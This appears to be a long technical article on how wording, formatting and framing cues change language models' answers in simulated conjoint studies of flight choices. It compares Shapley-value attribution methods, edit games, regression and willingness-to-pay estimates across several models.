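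A Shapley value averages many differences between scores, so rounding errors partly cancel. Alone effects and removal effects lack this averaging, because each is computed from only two scores. If removing a word changes Qwen's score by 0.3, the change may be entirely scoring error. The standard error of a Shapley value includes some of this error, because errors that differ from prompt to prompt widen the spread of the contributions. It doesn't include error in a score that many orders share, such as the baseline's.

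### Methods that need fewer prompts

Masking one word at a time is the substitute for order sampling that takes the least computation. Mohammadi describes a 2024 study by Hackmann and colleagues, who masked the words of a prompt's instructions this way and recorded how the model's outputs changed. For the flight question, this would take 50 prompts, a thousandth as many as the sampled word game. It measures the removal effect, which shows whether the prompt as written depends on a word. As in the earlier examples, the removal effect doesn't divide the response among the words, and it misses duplicates.

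TokenSHAP (Horovicz and Goldshmidt), which scores a new answer by its similarity to the original, also starts with every prompt that has exactly one token missing. It then adds a random sample of other combinations, whose size is a chosen fraction of all possible combinations.

When the fraction is zero, only the single removals remain, and TokenSHAP's credits (average similarity with a token minus average similarity without it) reduce to a simple formula:

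$$\text{credit}_i=\frac{n}{n-1}\,\big(\text{removal effect}_i-\text{average removal effect}\big)$$

So the ranking is the same as with one-at-a-time masking, but a piece with an average removal effect now gets zero credit. In the three-piece prompt, the removal effects are 4, 3 and 2, which gives credits of 1.5 for the instruction, 0 for the price and −1.5 for "costs". The price gets no credit even though removing it lowers the complete prompt's score by three quarters.

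Horovicz and Goldshmidt compared the estimates at various fractions with credits calculated from all combinations. Including the single removals kept the estimates fairly stable at low fractions, while adding a small random sample, around 20%, could introduce noise without much gain in accuracy. Accuracy improved from 40% upwards. This is little help for a long prompt, because 40% of 2⁴⁹ combinations is still over 200 trillion, and any fraction a researcher could realistically run is close to zero. Their published pseudocode also sets the number of combinations to the smaller of two quantities where they must have meant the larger, so a program that followed it exactly would never add a random combination.

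Long documents are harder because they contain thousands of tokens and the answers run to several words. *TextGenSHAP* (Enouen, Nakhost and colleagues, 2023) addresses this problem for question answering with Google's T5 models, which are small and old by present standards. It first computes credits for whole documents, then for sentences only in the documents that pass a threshold, and then for words only in the sentences that pass. This assumes that a document with little credit contains no important word, which can be false when two words in a document push the answer in opposite directions, or when two documents contain the same fact.

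Their other speed-ups do not change the results. Masked versions of a prompt often produce an answer the model has already given, so the program keeps a tree of earlier answers and checks in one pass whether the new answer is among them, instead of generating it token by token. For a version of T5 that encodes each passage separately, the program encodes each passage once and reuses the encodings for every combination.

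| Model and level of detail | Ordinary sampling | With hierarchy | With hierarchy and answer tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5-XXL, tokens | 20.3 hours | 2.0–4.8 hours | 1.1–4.2 hours |
| T5-large, tokens | 12.3 hours | 49 minutes–2.3 hours | 10–35 minutes |

These times are for one question with ten documents and 100 sampled orders, and the ranges reflect different thresholds. Reusing the encoded passages cut the time to compute document-level credits from 5.25 minutes to 8.5 seconds when the hardware processed 100 combinations at once. These methods would save little time on the flight question, because it has no documents to skip and its answer is a single token, so there is no generation to shorten.

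Another way to run fewer prompts is to assume that the score has a simple structure. The score of the three-piece prompt, for example, had three parts, and splitting each part equally among its pieces gave every Shapley value. A 49-piece prompt could have as many as 2⁴⁹ such parts. If only a few dozen matter, a method that finds them doesn't need to score every coalition.

Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025) built such a method, *SPEX*. They assume that few combinations matter and that these are small, usually with fewer than five pieces. In their example, a film review contains the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress". Methods that credit single words give positive credit to both "never" and "fails", whereas SPEX finds that the two matter as a pair. SPEX splits the score into parts with a related method, the Fourier transform, because noise distorts it less. It chooses which words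 to mask so that each important combination leaves a recognisable pattern in the scores, then decodes these patterns with a technique developed for correcting errors in noisy transmissions.

SPEX needs about 20,000 prompts for 100 pieces. Because this number grows only with the logarithm of the number of pieces, 49 pieces would still take about 17,000 prompts, a third as many as 1,000 orders need. SPEX saves much more on long inputs, and Kang and colleagues report that it handles about 1,000 pieces.

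In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) reduced the computation needed by also assuming that important combinations contain smaller important combinations. If three words matter together, some pairs of them probably do too. They checked this on film reviews and image captions by removing one piece at a time from each important combination. In more than 80% of cases, the remaining combination was also among the most important.

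Decision trees are good at learning this kind of structure. ProxySPEX masks random sets of words, records the model's scores and fits trees that predict the score from the list of words present. It then extracts the important combinations from the trees. In the experiments it used up to 8n log₂ n prompts, or about 2,200 for 49 pieces. Butler and colleagues found that ProxySPEX needed only a tenth as many prompts as SPEX to predict the model's response to new random masks equally well. Because fitting the trees also takes time, it was only about three times faster for a small text model and five times faster for a larger model of images and text.

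However, good predictions on random masks don't guarantee good Shapley values. If each of 49 pieces has an even chance of being present, almost all masks keep between 14 and 35 of them. The Shapley value gives more than half of its weight to coalitions outside this range, for which the trees had hardly any training examples. A price may also matter only when its label, the other flight and the instruction are all readable, so the combinations that matter in a choice question could be larger than these methods assume.

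When the trees are wrong, ProxySPEX reports the credits of the trees rather than those of the language model. Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, correct for this in a successor called ProxySHAP. Because Shapley values are additive, a piece's credit splits into two terms:

$$\phi_i(v)=\phi_i(\hat v)+\phi_i(v-\hat v)$$

Here v̂ is the trees' prediction. ProxySHAP calculates the first term exactly from the trees. The second term is the credit for the trees' errors, which ProxySHAP estimates from the prompts it has already scored. If the trees predict well, the errors are small and a rough estimate of their credit is enough. If they predict badly, the correction still moves the result towards the right value but makes it noisier.

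Thies and colleagues found that the correction reliably helped for credits of single pieces. For combinations of k pieces, the bound on the correction's variance grows in proportion to n^(k−1) divided by the number of prompts, so they recommend it mainly for games with fewer than 30 pieces. They report that ProxySHAP had lower errors than ProxySPEX across 54 data sets of tables, text, images and graphs. ProxySHAP also extracts the combinations from the trees much faster, which saves computing time after the language model has answered but does not reduce the number of prompts.

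### Models that return only text

The values and their error are harder to compute when the model's answer varies from run to run and its probabilities are unavailable. *llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) examines which properties of the Shapley value still hold in this case. In the three-piece prompt, the score of the instruction with the price is used twice, once as the result of adding the price and once as the starting point for adding "costs". If the program queries the model again for each use, it might get 1.9 and then 2.2. The two scores then don't cancel in the sum, so the credits no longer add up to the total.

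Storing the first answer to each partial prompt and reusing it solves this problem. It also reduces the number of calls from n2ⁿ to 2ⁿ, or from 10,240 to 1,024 for ten pieces. But the credits then describe only one set of random answers and look steadier than the model is. Averaging several answers before storing them takes more calls but better reflects the model's typical behaviour.

According to Naudot and colleagues, two other properties hold even with fresh answers: equal pieces receive equal credit, and a piece without effect receives zero. They mean this conditionally, so a piece's credit is zero if the measured scores with and without it are identical in every coalition. When answers vary at random, a piece with no influence will hardly ever produce identical scores, so it will receive a small credit. A researcher therefore has to compare small credits with the noise before interpreting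 them.

The same paper describes a variant that needs fewer prompts by sliding a window along the text. It computes Shapley values for the pieces inside the window while keeping everything outside it, then averages each piece's values over the windows that contain it. With a window of three, 49 pieces would take at most 376 prompts. Because most of the prompt is always present, the results lean towards removal effects. For the three-piece prompt in the order instruction, price, "costs", a window of two gives 2.5, 1.75 and 1, which add up to 5.25 instead of 4.

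Naudot and colleagues tested these variants on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini, which was asked to name a likely disease from a list of four to ten symptoms. Shapley values computed from stored answers stayed closest to those computed from fresh answers. Values from single removals fluctuated more, and those from a window of three fell in between. The test covered only one model and prompts of at most ten pieces, and the fresh-answer values used as the standard were themselves noisy.

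For a two-way choice, the researcher can sample replies restricted to the two letters. Mohammadi adds that if the restriction is a required answer format, the model receives that format as extra tokens, so the researcher has to report it as part of the prompt. The provider may also change the model without notice, possibly during a run.

Estimating log-odds from sampled replies takes many replies. With 1,000 replies and an even split, the standard error of a single score is about 0.06. At a probability of 0.99 it is about 0.32, and if no reply is "B", the estimate is infinite. Scoring 50,000 prompts with 1,000 replies each would take 50 million replies.

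Estimating the probability of "A" takes far fewer replies. A single reply, counted as 1 for "A" and 0 for "B", is correct on average, and averaging over orders reduces the noise. With one reply per prompt and 1,000 orders, each credit would have a standard error of roughly 0.02 in probability when the answers are near fifty-fifty. This is precise enough to find the most influential pieces, but not to rank the small ones.

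Someone who only wants to know whether a particular word matters can skip the Shapley value and compare replies to the prompt with and without that word. A thousand replies to each version would be enough to detect a change like the one from 0.438 to 0.531, which is about four times the standard error of the difference. Repeating the test for all 49 pieces would take 50,000 replies and, at the usual 5% level, would flag two or three pieces by chance even if none had any effect.

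## Measuring changes of wording beside a change of price

In a real choice study, the model answers complete questions, so the practical concern is that an equally reasonable wording would have produced a different answer. A researcher can test this by writing the question the other way and comparing the two scores. The comparison takes only two prompts, and because neither contains placeholders such as underscores, the result doesn't depend on what replaces a missing word.

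Word-game credit poorly predicts what such a test will find. In the 2026 version, Mohammadi ranked ten changes of wording and layout by the size of their effect, then by the word-game credit of the words they touched. The median rank correlation between the two rankings ranged from 0.07 to 0.27 across his four models. Close agreement was unlikely because masking and rewording are different changes. For example, masking the instruction to answer with one letter leaves the model without a task, while rewording it as "Reply with one letter" keeps the task the same.

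### Inserted spaces and blank lines

The simplest test adds characters without changing any words. Mohammadi inserted up to 20 zero-width spaces, 50 ordinary spaces or 200 line breaks after the opening question about the two flights, and scored the prompt at every count. The four zero-width spaces described earlier changed Muse Glimmer's score by 0.375. Five blank lines lowered Gemma 4 12B's probability of choosing the cheaper flight from 0.915 to 0.593, a change of −2.0 in log-odds.

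The blank lines moved Gemma 4 12B's score more than five times as far as the invisible characters moved Muse Glimmer's, but only the invisible characters changed which flight the model preferred. An answer reverses when the score crosses zero, so the starting score matters as much as the size of the shift. Gemma 4 12B went from 2.38 to 0.38 and still favoured the cheaper flight, while Muse Glimmer started at −0.25 and needed a shift of just over 0.25 to reverse. A shift of 0.375 could not have reversed any of Muse Glimmer's answers to questions with a clearly better flight, because its margins on those questions were all above 2.3.

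Small shifts are therefore most likely to change a model's answer when it is almost evenly split between the options. Those questions tend to involve trade-offs, which a conjoint study depends on because a question with an obviously better option reveals little about what an hour is worth to the buyer.

Counting reversals can miss large changes in how often a model chooses each flight. Gemma 4 12B still preferred the cheaper flight after five blank lines were added, but in a thousand replies its choices of that flight would fall from about 915 to about 593. Changes in log-odds can also be hard to see in the probabilities. Gemma 4 31B never gave the cheaper flight a probability above one in a thousand, whatever the number of line breaks, but its score varied by 5.19 log-odds, the widest range of the four models. If its highest probability was one in a thousand, its lowest was about one in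 180,000, a difference with no practical effect on this question.

Mohammadi chose the two opening examples to show that such movement is possible, and a real questionnaire would not contain 200 line breaks. But for Muse Glimmer and both Gemma models, adding 1, 5, 20 or 100 line breaks changed the score at least once on each of the sixteen flight questions. Qwen's scores changed less, and the changes were harder to distinguish from its scoring error of up to 0.31.

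### Ten edits in every combination

Two researchers who write the same question independently will word several details differently. The edit game assigns each difference a share of their combined effect. Its baseline is the original question, and each piece is an edit that the researcher can make or leave out, so every prompt in the game is a complete question.

Mohammadi used ten edits for the flight question, four that change words and six that change only spacing, punctuation or line breaks. He left out two more ("would you choose" for "do you prefer", and "between Chicago and Atlanta" for "from Chicago to Atlanta") because it is debatable whether they preserve the meaning. The table shows how the edits affect Muse Glimmer's answer when the prices stay the same. An edit's alone effect is its effect when it is the only edit made. Its removal effect is how much the combined effect of all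 the edits falls when that edit is undone.

| Edit | Alone effect | Shapley value | Removal effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| "the following" becomes "these" | 0.00 | −0.09 | −0.25 |
| "costs" becomes "is priced at" | 0.38 | 0.09 | −0.12 |
| "Flight" becomes "Option" in both option lines | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| "Answer with a single letter" becomes "Reply with one letter" | −0.25 | −0.15 | −0.12 |
| Blank line after the question | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
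| Both options on one line | 0.38 | −0.08 | −0.38 |
| Semicolon instead of comma after each price | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.00 |
| Two spaces after each option label | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| Space after the question mark | 0.25 | −0.01 | 0.00 |
| Parentheses around "A or B" | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Sum | 2.00 | 0.50 | −0.37 |

The Shapley values add up to the combined effect, so all ten edits together raise the score by about 0.5, from −0.25 to 0.25. The probability of "A" rises from 0.438 to about 0.56, and the preferred flight changes. Because the edits interact, their combined effect can't be predicted by adding up their individual effects. Adding the effects of making each edit alone would predict a rise of 2.0 and a probability of 0.85, while adding the removal effects would predict a slight fall.

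Putting both options on one line interacts strongly with the other edits. It raises the score by 0.38 when it is the only edit, but lowers the score by 0.38 when it is added after the other nine. Its Shapley value of −0.08 could easily be mistaken for no effect, so Mohammadi also reports the other two numbers.

### Adding a price change

A credit of 0.34 for writing "Option" instead of "Flight" is hard to judge without a comparison, so the edit game has an eleventh piece that switches Flight A's price between $200 and $350. The edits change separate parts of the text, so each of the 2,048 combinations produces one prompt, regardless of the order of the changes.

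In the running example, the switch raises Flight A's price by $150. Both flights then cost $350 and Flight A still takes three hours longer, so the trade-off becomes an easy choice. Muse Glimmer's score fell by 3.25 when the price was the only change, and by 2.50 when all ten wording edits were already in place. The effect the study is meant to measure was therefore about a quarter smaller with the edited wording.

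With these numbers, the total can be divided by hand if the ten edits count as one piece:

| Order | Price change adds | Ten edits add | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price first | −3.25 | +1.25 | −2.00 |
| Edits first | −2.50 | +0.50 | −2.00 |
| Average | −2.88 | +0.88 | −2.00 |

The edits contribute 0.50 if they are made before the price change and 1.25 if they are made after it. Without a rule for dividing the total, a researcher could report either figure as the edits' contribution.

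To summarize all sixteen flight questions, Mohammadi divided the size of the credit for the price change by the sum of the sizes of the credits for the ten edits. The third column below gives ten times this ratio, which compares the price change with an average edit.

| Model | Flights: price credit over summed edit credit, median (middle half) | Price credit over average edit | Hotels | Smartphones |
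|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 1.4 (0.41–3.8) | 14 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| Muse Glimmer | 1.1 (0.26–2.2) | 11 | 0.96 | 1.4 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 3.4 (1.3–14) | 34 | 2.1 | 2.6 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 4.2 (2.4–9.8) | 42 | 1.8 | 3.1 |

For Qwen and Muse Glimmer, the ten edits together received more credit than the price change on half of the flight questions. For the Gemma models, the price change received more on three quarters of them. No single edit came close to the price change in median credit. Muse Glimmer's most influential edit, the parentheses around the two letters, had a median of 0.33, compared with 1.51 for the price change. For Qwen, the reworded instruction had a median of 0.68, compared with 3.88 for the price change.

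The ratio depends on the choice of edits and price change as well as on the model. Using twenty edits of similar strength would roughly halve it, and a smaller price change would probably lower it too. The hotel and smartphone games have eleven edits instead of ten, so their ratios are not quite comparable with those for flights. When Mohammadi had Gemma 4 31B write an alternative set of edits, the retained edits differed only in the instruction, which became "Respond with a single letter". This change raised Qwen's median ratio from 1.4 to 1.8.

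Summing the sizes also ignores direction. In Muse Glimmer's ten-edit game above, the sizes add up to 1.16, but the edits partly cancel out and together move the score by only 0.5. The sum therefore overstates the difference between the answers two researchers would get if one used the original wording and the other made all ten edits.

### The effect on willingness to pay

Market researchers usually want a figure in dollars. To get one, Mohammadi fitted the scores of the sixteen flight questions to the differences in price and travel time, separately for each of the 1,024 wordings. Dividing the effect of an hour by the effect of a dollar gives the amount the simulated customer would pay to save an hour.

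| Model | Original wording | Lowest of 1,024 wordings | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | $54.59 | $49.78 | $64.54 |
| Muse Glimmer | $60.85 | $46.95 | $85.52 |
| Gemma 4 31B | $50.94 | $44.09 | $56.51 |
| Gemma 4 12B | $50.83 | $45.24 | $59.78 |

An airline that relied on Muse Glimmer could conclude that saving three hours is worth $141 or $257, depending on the wording. These are the lowest and highest estimates from a thousand wordings, and most estimates lie closer together. When only the six formatting edits vary, Muse Glimmer's estimates still have a standard deviation of about $10, compared with $1.50 to $2.10 for the other models.

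The fits are rough because each attribute has only two levels, and the very large scores on questions with a clearly better flight don't follow a straight line well. The differences between wordings are more informative than the dollar amounts, because every wording went through the same calculation.

### Other studies of wording and format

Researchers had measured how format affects test scores before anyone compared that effect with a price change's. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) reports that Sclar and colleagues varied only separators, capital letters and spacing, and found in 2024 that accuracy could change by up to 76 percentage points on some models. According to *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026), Mizrahi and colleagues tested paraphrased instructions the same year on 20 models and 39 tasks, with more than 6.5 million instances, and found that paraphrases changed the models'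 ranking as well as their scores.

The 76 points are a maximum, measured on models that are now old. *PromptResponse* (2026) reports a later comparison of plain text and three structured formats, in which the choice of format affected GPT-4 less than GPT-3.5, but no format was best everywhere. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026), a survey of OpenAI's models, describes a change in the kind of sensitivity. Later models may no longer need carefully written examples, but they can still react to phrasing, the requested output format and the tools available to them.

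Some of the measured sensitivity comes from the way researchers mark answers. *Format Sensitivity Index* (2026) tested four models on seven tasks with five kinds of formatting instructions, collecting 140,000 answers. Sensitivity differed sharply between models, and much of the difference in accuracy depended on whether a program could extract the answer from the reply, since a correct answer in the wrong form scores zero.

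Hua, Tang and colleagues took this objection further in *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025). They gave seven models twelve wordings of the questions in six tests and marked the answers in two ways. Conventional marking compares the probabilities of the answer options or matches the text of the reply against a pattern. In the other method, a second language model judges whether the reply means the same as the correct answer. On ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice test, the standard deviation of Gemma 2's accuracy across the twelve wordings fell from 0.28 with conventional marking to 0.005 with the judge. The average correlation between rankings of four open models under different wordings rose from 0.30 to 0.92. On a mathematics test where conventional marking recognised equivalent expressions, the two methods gave similarly stable results.

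This is good evidence that crude marking exaggerates sensitivity in tests with correct answers, but it doesn't show that individual answers stay the same. For each test, Hua and colleagues also had people mark one model's replies to 50 questions. All twelve wordings led to the same verdict on 73% of the questions, with a low of 52% on a set of difficult science questions. On the rest, at least one wording changed whether the answer was right. Average accuracy can stay level because gains on some questions offset losses on others.

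The objection partly applies to the flight results, because the log-odds of "A" against "B" also compare the probabilities of answer options. But the two letters held most of the probability on nearly all of Mohammadi's unedited questions, so the models would rarely have answered in another form. The two sets of results are probably compatible, because when a model can identify the correct answer, its margin is usually wide enough that a shift of half a log-odds unit doesn't change its choice. The margin is often narrower in a trade-off between two flights, which has no correct answer.

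Language models that act as judges are also sensitive to trivial text. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), GPT-4o marked replies consisting only of punctuation as correct in up to 35% of cases. *PromptResponse* summarises work by Leiter and Eger, who tried more than 720 prompts for models that grade translations and summaries, and found that changing the numerical range of the grades could strongly affect the rankings. Hua and colleagues partly guarded against this sensitivity by comparing their judge with human markers, who largely agreed with it.

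Mohammadi cites two studies closer to market research that also find effects of presentation. Brucks and Toubia (2025) showed that the layout of a request can create spurious patterns in a model's answers. Allouah and colleagues (2026) studied shopping agents, which are programs that use a language model to choose products for a customer. The agents' choices changed with a product's position on the page, a "sponsored" tag and small changes to its description. A sponsored tag and a new description can carry information about the product, so those effects are not all noise. Position is a clearer case of noise, since moving a product on the page does not change the product.

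### Estimating the effects by regression

Regression is another way to analyse complete prompts. Lauziere, Daugherty and Kushner (2026), in *A Regression Framework for Understanding Prompt Component Impact on LLM Performance*, applied it to the sum "3+2=". Before the sum, each prompt had one of seven opening texts or none, and any selection from ten worked examples, five of which were wrong. They ran all 8,192 possible prompts (8 × 2¹⁰) on Mistral 7B and on GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model. The score was the probability that the reply began with "5", divided by the same probability for the bare sum.

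A regression then estimates one number for each part of the prompt:

$$\text{score} = \beta_0 + \sum_i \beta_i x_i + \text{error}$$

Here x_i is 1 if part i is present and 0 otherwise. This equation explained about three quarters of the variation in both models' scores. Its estimates had correlations of 0.969 and 0.997 with Shapley values adapted to the design.

The close agreement is partly a result of how the two measures are calculated. When the data contain every combination of parts, each regression estimate is the Banzhaf value, which TokenSHAP approximates. It is the average effect of adding a part, with all combinations of the other parts weighted equally. The Shapley value averages the same differences with different weights, so a high correlation between the two doesn't test whether either describes the model well.

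The constant β₀ is a better test. It should equal the score of the bare sum, which is 1 by definition, but the estimates were 1.60 for Mistral and 3.32 for GPT-OSS-20B. An equation that works well on average can therefore be wrong by a factor of three for the simplest prompt in the set. As with the ten edits to the flight question, the separate effects don't sum to the combined effect.

Lauziere and colleagues therefore also fitted extra terms for combinations of examples. Nearly all the pairs that mattered contained at least one wrong example (18 of 19 for Mistral and 20 of 21 for GPT-OSS-20B). When both were wrong, the extra term was usually positive, so a second wrong example tended to do less harm than the first.

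One of the opening texts was a single underscore, included to measure the effect of text that carries no information. For Mistral, its effect was indistinguishable from zero. For GPT-OSS-20B, it lowered the score by 0.23, or about five percentage points of probability. The GPT-OSS-20B result is direct evidence, though from one sum, that the usual placeholder in the word game can affect an answer by itself.

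The opening "Pretend you're a math expert" lowered GPT-OSS-20B's score by 3.06, far more than any wrong example did. The score counts any reply that doesn't begin with a digit as a failure, so the drop may mean only that the model began its reply with a word.

Regression is convenient when parts are alternatives, such as several versions of an instruction, because the ordinary Shapley value assumes that any set of parts can be present together. Regression also works on a sample of the combinations. But with interactions this strong, the researcher has to choose which ones to include in the equation, and that choice affects what the estimates mean.

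### A plan before the first prompt

Mohammadi recommends three steps and advises researchers to stop once they have answered their question. The first is to make single changes, at two prompts each, to test whether a result survives a change of layout or a synonym. If several changes matter, the second step is the edit game, which divides their combined effect among them, preferably with a price change included. A small version with the six formatting edits and the price change takes 128 prompts per question. The word game comes last because it needs the most prompts and measures only how much of the response to one particular prompt depends on the product facts.

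The order also puts the most direct evidence first. Anyone can repeat the single changes and edits, and they use prompts that could appear in a real study, unlike most of the prompts in the word game.

Before running these tests, the researcher should write down which single changes to test and which edits to include, and classify each as a rewording or as a change meant to affect the answer. For the word game, the plan should also state the pieces and the placeholder. Without a plan, the researcher can easily keep the wording that gives the hoped-for result, which Mohammadi calls prompt hacking. With Muse Glimmer, a consultant who wanted travel time to look valuable could search the 1,024 wordings and report $85 an hour from a question that no reader would find odd.

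Experiments on real customers already produce false findings. Mohammadi cites an estimate by Berman and Van den Bulte that about one in five statistically significant results in firms' website tests reflects no real effect. Simulated customers increase the risk because a firm can try far more variants of a question on them.

Classifying the edits takes judgement, as the two that Mohammadi excluded show. "Would you choose" asks for a decision and "do you prefer" asks for an attitude, so leaving out that edit is defensible. But his models had already scored the prompts that contained the excluded edits, and he recalculated the credits from the stored scores without those edits. Recalculating was correct, because deleting two rows from the larger game's results would have left the other credits averaged over combinations that included the excluded edits. A dated plan would let readers check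 whether he decided on the exclusions before seeing the results.

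## Checking whether a framing effect survives rewording

A framing effect occurs when presenting the same fact differently changes someone's choice. *CBEval* (Shaikh, Dandekar and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a surgery that patients are more likely to choose when told that 80% survive it than when told that 20% die. Mohammadi traces the idea to a 1979 paper by the psychologists Kahneman and Tversky, and attributes the effect mainly to people's tendency to avoid risk when they stand to gain and seek it when they stand to lose.

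His own tests use the word "only" before a price, which is a looser kind of frame and involves no risk. In the flight question, writing "costs only $200" for Flight A raised Muse Glimmer's probability of choosing that flight from 0.438 to 0.531. Four invisible characters produced exactly the same rise, so a shift of this size doesn't show that the model responded to the meaning of "only". If the model did respond to the meaning, "only" should also raise the probability of the cheaper flight when the rest of the question is worded differently.

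### Evidence from single wordings

Earlier studies disagree about how much language models share human biases. According to Mohammadi's 2024 review, Jones and Steinhardt found framing effects in Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code. Hagendorff and Fabi found that GPT-3 made human-like intuitive errors, while GPT-4 avoided them. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi concluded that models are irrational, but inconsistently and in ways that differ from human biases. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) reported that language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decisions.

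Shaikh and colleagues combined a framing test with Shapley values. They asked GPT-4o which of two stocks, A or B, it would invest in if stock B made a profit 70% of the time. GPT-4o strongly preferred B. When the question said instead that B made a loss 30% of the time, GPT-4o preferred A. To save computation, they kept some words in every partial prompt and divided the credit among the rest. In the profit version, "B" and "70%" received the most credit for choosing B, and "profit" received a moderate amount. In the loss version, "loss" received the most credit, which counted strongly against B.

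GPT-4o's answer clearly changed, but the two versions are not quite equivalent. A stock that makes a profit 70% of the time may break even in some of the remaining cases, and neither version gives the size of the gains and losses or any information about stock A. GPT-4o also chose A at every loss rate above zero, so it may simply have treated "loss" as a reason to pick the other stock. The credits can't rule this out, because "loss" would receive a large negative credit either way.

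GPT-4o-mini, a smaller model, tolerated loss rates of up to 20%. Shaikh and colleagues interpreted this as more robust reasoning, but they had assigned the losses to stock A for GPT-4o-mini and to stock B for GPT-4o. A preference for one of the letters could explain part of the difference.

### The 2024 test: "only" before the higher price

In 2024, Mohammadi asked three sizes of Meta's Llama 2 to choose between two flights. Flight A cost $400 and took 7 hours, and Flight B cost $600 and took 5 hours. Adding "only" before the $600 made Llama-2-70B-Chat, the largest of the three, more likely to choose Flight B. The word's Shapley value was 0.08 in favour of B, measured in probability.

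He then replaced "Flight" with "Option" and "Costs" with "Priced at", and kept "only". The probability of B fell below its level in the original question without the cue. He concluded that the rewording had removed the apparent framing effect, which cast doubt on whether the effect had been real.

This conclusion needs a fourth prompt, with the synonyms but without "only", and the 2024 text doesn't report one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that B has a probability of 0.40 in the original question, 0.55 when "only" is added, and 0.35 when the synonyms are then substituted. If the probability with the synonyms but without "only" is 0.20, the cue still adds 0.15, so the effect has survived in full and the synonyms have lowered the starting probability. This could have happened, because the same paper reports that a slight rewording without any framing cue nearly doubled the probability of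 B.

Mohammadi also chose the synonyms for high-credit words to make the effect disappear. Someone who searches for a wording without an effect can often find one, even if the effect is present in nearly every other wording.

Mohammadi's other argument was that the credits barely changed when he added "only". The cosine similarity between the two sets of credits, ignoring signs and leaving out "only", was about 0.90. But the two prompts differ by a single word, so their credits would probably be similar whether or not the framing effect was genuine. The main exception was the price of Flight A, whose share of the credit rose from 2.8% to 4.6%. He suggested that the cue made the model examine prices more closely. Without an error estimate for either figure, it is hard to know whether the rise was real.

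### The 2026 test: "only" before the lower price

The 2026 version uses different models and puts the cue before the lower price, where "only" is more natural, so it is not an exact replication. Mohammadi also scored each of the 1,024 wordings from the edit game with and without "only", a comparison missing in 2024. The difference between the two scores is the cue's effect in that wording.

Eight of the sixteen flight questions have unequal prices. In six of these, the cheaper flight is clearly better, so the informative cases are the two that trade price against speed. Flight A is cheaper and slower in the running question, and the other question swaps the two offers. In the table, a positive effect means that "only" moved the score toward the cheaper flight, as intended.

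| Model | Cheaper flight | Effect in original wording (log-odds) | Wordings where "only" helped it | No change | Wordings where "only" hurt it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | A | −0.38 | 133 | 557 | 334 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | B | −0.62 | 0 | 66 | 958 |
| Muse Glimmer | A | 0.38 | 347 | 248 | 429 |
| Muse Glimmer | B | −0.12 | 296 | 336 | 392 |
| Gemma 4 31B | A | −3.44 | 3 | 0 | 1,021 |
| Gemma 4 31B | B | −3.37 | 15 | 4 | 1,005 |
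| Gemma 4 12B | A | −1.00 | 23 | 7 | 994 |
| Gemma 4 12B | B | −3.38 | 6 | 9 | 1,009 |

The rise from 0.438 to 0.531, in the third row, is the only one of the eight cases in which the cue worked as intended in the original wording. It also looks like an exception compared with Muse Glimmer's answers to the other questions. In the original wording, "only" moved the score away from the cheaper flight on all seven of the other questions with unequal prices. On the six easy ones, it did so in 612 to 946 of the 1,024 wordings, though the shifts in the original wording were too small to change the choice.

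Across all wordings of the running question, the cue's average effect for Muse Glimmer was close to zero, at −0.01. Its Shapley value was slightly positive, at 0.03, because the original question alone gets one eleventh of the weight and contributes 0.375/11, or 0.034. The other 1,023 wordings together add almost nothing.

The "no change" column partly reflects the coarse steps in Muse Glimmer's scores and the error in Qwen's. For Qwen, Mohammadi counted every effect of up to 0.31 as no change, so many of the 557 wordings in the first row may have had small effects in either direction.

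The 1,024 wordings are also not independent experiments, since they all combine the same ten edits. If a single edit reversed the cue's effect, the effect would run in one direction in 512 wordings and in the opposite direction in the other 512, and one interaction would explain all the contradictory results. The counts describe how often the direction changes within this set of wordings, but they don't estimate how often it would change among all the ways a researcher might write the question.

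For Muse Glimmer, the counts are enough to reject a claim based on the original wording. A researcher who tested that question once would report a framing effect, but another who used an equally good wording could report no effect or the opposite one. Either result would be weak evidence of how the model treats the word "only".

In the Gemma models, "only" lowered the probability of choosing the cheaper flight in at least 994 of the 1,024 wordings on both trade-offs, so the effect survives rewording and is not noise. In the original wording of the running question, "only" lowered Gemma 4 12B's probability of choosing the cheaper flight from 0.915 to about 0.80. A firm that simulates customers with this model would see the same reversed effect almost every time, and might wrongly drop "only" from its advertisements.

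A stable effect can therefore show that the phrase affects this model's choice without showing that the model shares the human response to favourable framing. The reason for the reversal is unknown. For instance, the model might associate "only" with poor quality, or the word might draw its attention to a price comparison, after which it favours speed. The counts fit both explanations equally well.

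### A second cue: "as much as"

Mohammadi's second cue, "costs as much as $350", is meant to make the pricier flight look expensive. Like the first cue, it should favour the cheaper flight, so the signs below mean the same as before.

| Model | Cheaper flight | Effect in original wording (log-odds) | Wordings where the cue helped it | No change | Wordings where the cue hurt it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
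| Qwen 3.8 27B | A | 0.75 | 988 | 36 | 0 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | B | 1.12 | 967 | 52 | 5 |
| Muse Glimmer | A | −0.63 | 0 | 0 | 1,024 |
| Muse Glimmer | B | 0.13 | 261 | 344 | 419 |
| Gemma 4 31B | A | −2.88 | 31 | 2 | 991 |
| Gemma 4 31B | B | −12.62 | 243 | 6 | 775 |
| Gemma 4 12B | A | −1.75 | 21 | 2 | 1,001 |
| Gemma 4 12B | B | 2.62 | 783 | 25 | 216 |

Qwen's response is the best evidence for a framing effect in either table. The cue shifted Qwen toward the cheaper flight on both trade-offs and in nearly every wording. A general preference for one letter can't explain this, because the offers swap places between the two questions. The effect doesn't extend to the other cue, "only", which mostly had no measurable effect on Qwen or shifted it in the wrong direction.

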